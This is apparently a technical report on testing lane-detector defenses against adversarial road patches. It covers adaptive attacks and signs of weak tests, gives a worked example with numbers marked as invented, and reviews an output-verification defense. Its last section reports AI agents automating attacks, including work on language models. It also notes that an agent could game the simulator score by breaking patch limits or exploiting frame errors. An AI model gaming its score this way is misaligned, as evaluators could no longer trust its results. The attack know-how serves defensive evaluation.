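Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the strongest attack on each example instead of averaging each attack over all examples. In lane centering, a scenario counts as broken if any allowed patch takes the car out of its lane in time, whichever method found the patch. If BPDA succeeds in half of the scenarios and a different search succeeds in the other half, each method scores 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds in all of them.

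The same filter, with the same settings, must also drive the clips without a patch to give the benign success rate.

### Signs that the test is too weak

More optimization steps should raise the attack's success rate at first, then stop making a difference. If doubling the number of steps no longer changes the success rate, the attack has probably converged. A success rate that is still rising is a warning sign, as is a long attack that does no better than a single step. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks on ordinary image classifiers generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million.

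The table adapts this and other checks from their guide to lane centering.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success still rises when the steps double | The attack has not converged | Continue until the curve is flat |
| Many steps do no better than one | The gradient is misleading or the steps are too large | Check the stand-in and the step size |
| A search without gradients beats the gradient attack | The filter or the code hides the useful gradient | Study the scenarios where only that search succeeds |
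| Patches made without the filter beat adaptive ones | The adaptive optimization is going wrong | Start from those patches |
| Allowing brighter stains lowers attack success | The optimizer is missing patches it could already use | Try more starting points |
| An attack on a random filter fails even with the draws frozen | Randomness is not the cause | Repair the attack before using EOT |
| An attack of unlimited size fails | The attack or the simulation is probably faulty | Check each stage separately |

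A search without gradients can score patches by the car's actual deviation, so it avoids both the rounding problem and the choice of objective. But it can be slow. Carlini and colleagues say that such attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. If each query simulates 50 frames at 5 milliseconds per frame, 100,000 queries would take about 7 hours per scenario, or 23 days for all 80 scenarios on one chip. They also warn that these searches do poorly against randomized defenses, so a failed search is weak evidence that a noise filter works.

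The unlimited attack should be free to cover the real lane lines and paint a different lane, because a working detector should follow the painted lane. If the patch is too short, it can pass out of view before the steering has turned far enough to take the car out of its lane, so the evaluator should lift the limit on the patch's length as well as its brightness. A filter that keeps the detector from finding any lane would defeat even this attack, but it would also fail the drives without a patch.

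With little extra work, the evaluator can also run the complete adaptive attack on 7-bit rounding, which barely changes the frame. If the attack succeeds much less often than it does without a filter, the BPDA code probably contains an error. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of trial on defenses known to be weak, though they caution that a useless defense could still pass every item on their checklist.

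### An invented example

Suppose a supplier offers a rounding filter for an OpenPilot-like system. The numbers in this example are invented. Without the filter, the attack succeeds in all 80 scenarios, taking 0.9 seconds on average. With the filter and no patch, the car stays in its lane in all 40 clips.

| Attack with the filter on | Successes out of 80 | Average time to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|
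| Fixed attack | 18 (23%) | 1.6 s |
| BPDA, 500 steps | 57 (71%) | 1.2 s |
| BPDA, 1,000 steps | 69 (86%) | 1.1 s |
| BPDA, 2,000 steps | 70 (88%) | 1.1 s |
| Search without gradients | 34 (43%) | 1.4 s |
| Best allowed patch in each scenario | 73 (91%) | 1.1 s |
| BPDA, unlimited patch | 80 (100%) | 0.8 s |

A supplier who ran only the fixed attack could advertise a filter that stops 77% of attacks without making normal driving worse. The same filter stops 9% of attacks that use the strongest allowed patches, but an evaluator who ended the adaptive attack after 500 steps would have reported 29%.

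The checks support the adaptive result. Doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 added only one success, and the unlimited attack always worked. The gradient-free search did worse overall but succeeded in three scenarios where BPDA failed, so BPDA's gradients are imperfect and the true success rate may be above 91%.

The evaluator should reject the filter as a protection against road patches. More testing can't change that conclusion, because the evaluator already has 73 working patches and a better attack could only add more.

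The opposite decision would need more evidence than a low adaptive score. If BPDA had also succeeded only 18 times, the evaluator would first have to rule out a weak attack, preferably by asking a separate team to attack the filter. The filter would then need testing on far more normal driving, since 40 clips without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 7%.

### What researchers have tested on lane detectors

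No published study appears to have used BPDA or EOT to attack a lane detector through any of these five filters. The dirty road patch study used EOT only to account for viewpoint changes and does not specify whether it re-optimized the patches for its filter test. The sunlight study used a fixed attack. Most known defeats of these filters come from image classification.

The closest adaptive test on lane detection concerns a different kind of defense. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, leave the camera frame alone and check the detector's output. For each lane line that the detector reports, their verifier works as follows:

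1. It fits a third-degree polynomial to the reported points.
2. At each point on the curve, it takes a short row of pixels across the line from the camera frame.
3. It stacks these rows into a straightened image of 128 by 40 pixels.
4. A small neural network with three layers classifies the image as a real or fake lane line.

In the straightened image, a real line runs down the middle even on a curved road. Where a false line has left the paint, the middle of the image shows something else, such as bare asphalt. The researchers trained the network on real lines from TuSimple, a public collection of road images, and on false lines that start at real paint and drift away with distance.

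They argue for checking the output because verification is easier than detection. A detector has to find an unknown number of lines in a changing scene, while the verifier receives a location and outputs yes or no. The verifier can therefore be small and fast, adding about 3 milliseconds per frame, and it works with any detector without retraining the detector. It also avoids the main problem with filters, which have to remove stains and preserve thin lines without knowing where either is.

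The researchers tested two attacks on the detector LaneNet. The bounded attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255. The patch attack could change pixels by any amount, but only inside a square of at most 100 by 100 pixels. At a setting that wrongly flagged about 4% to 5% of real lines, the verifier caught 96% of false lines from fixed bounded attacks, 90% from adaptive bounded attacks and at least 98% from patch attacks.

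These rates depend strongly on how many false alarms the car can tolerate. The table includes only patches that shrink with distance, as a square on the road would.

| Real lines wrongly flagged | Missed, fixed bounded attack | Missed, adaptive bounded attack | Missed, adaptive patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

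With two lane lines and twenty frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces two false alarms every second. A 1% rate still produces one every 2.5 seconds, and at that setting the verifier misses half of the adaptive bounded attacks. Combining alarms over several frames might help, but the researchers tested only single frames and did no driving tests. They also don't specify what the car should do after an alarm.

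The adaptive attack was probably weak. The step that straightens the line blocked the gradient, so the researchers first fooled the detector, then altered the straightened image to fool the verifier and copied those changes back into the frame. The second change can undo part of the first. When they repeated the two stages up to four times, the share of false lines missed fell from 9.8% to 4.4%. Extra rounds should never help the defender, because an attacker could keep the best result from any round.

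A stronger attack seems feasible. The attacker chooses the false line in advance and can hold its curve fixed. The straightening step then only copies pixels from known positions, so gradients pass through it normally and one optimization can target both the detector and the verifier. Xu, Ju and Wagner leave a differentiable attack to future work.

The 98% for patches is also less impressive than it looks, because the patches changed the detected lane only near the patch. Intersection over union between the detected lanes and the attacker's target averaged at most 0.21 even without the verifier, compared with 0.72 for the bounded attack. To keep the attack stable, the researchers also gave the verifier the intended false line instead of the line the detector reported. A dirty road patch is much larger and bends the whole lane, so its success against the verifier could be quite different.

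Sato and colleagues suggest another check on the output, which compares the detected lane with a detailed stored map. Carmakers would have to map every road and keep the maps current. Errors in the car's estimated position could also cause false alarms.

### Letting AI agents build the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned by hand to the defense it targets. AI agents have since automated part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents break published defenses for image classifiers. The agent receives a paper and its code, and has to produce images that defeat the defense.

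| Agent | Real research code | Simplified exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* lists 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 exercises from a self-study course. Published attacks had already broken some of the defenses, so the models may have seen solutions during training. But giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Both Claude models in the table are now well over a year old, and current agents can probably break more of the defenses.

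More recent work suggests the same, although it concerns language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Human labor has long been the most demanding part of adaptively testing image defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple gradient programs break these defenses far more effectively than people can by hand, but someone has to write the right program for each one. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. An agent that can do both would remove much of this work for testers and attackers alike.

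A lane-centering test suits an agent because the simulator returns a clear score, the distance the car has moved. But the agent may raise that score through shortcuts, such as making stains brighter than the rules allow or designing a patch that exploits an error in the synthesized frames. The evaluator should therefore check that the patch stays within its limits and score the final drive with separate code that the agent can't change.
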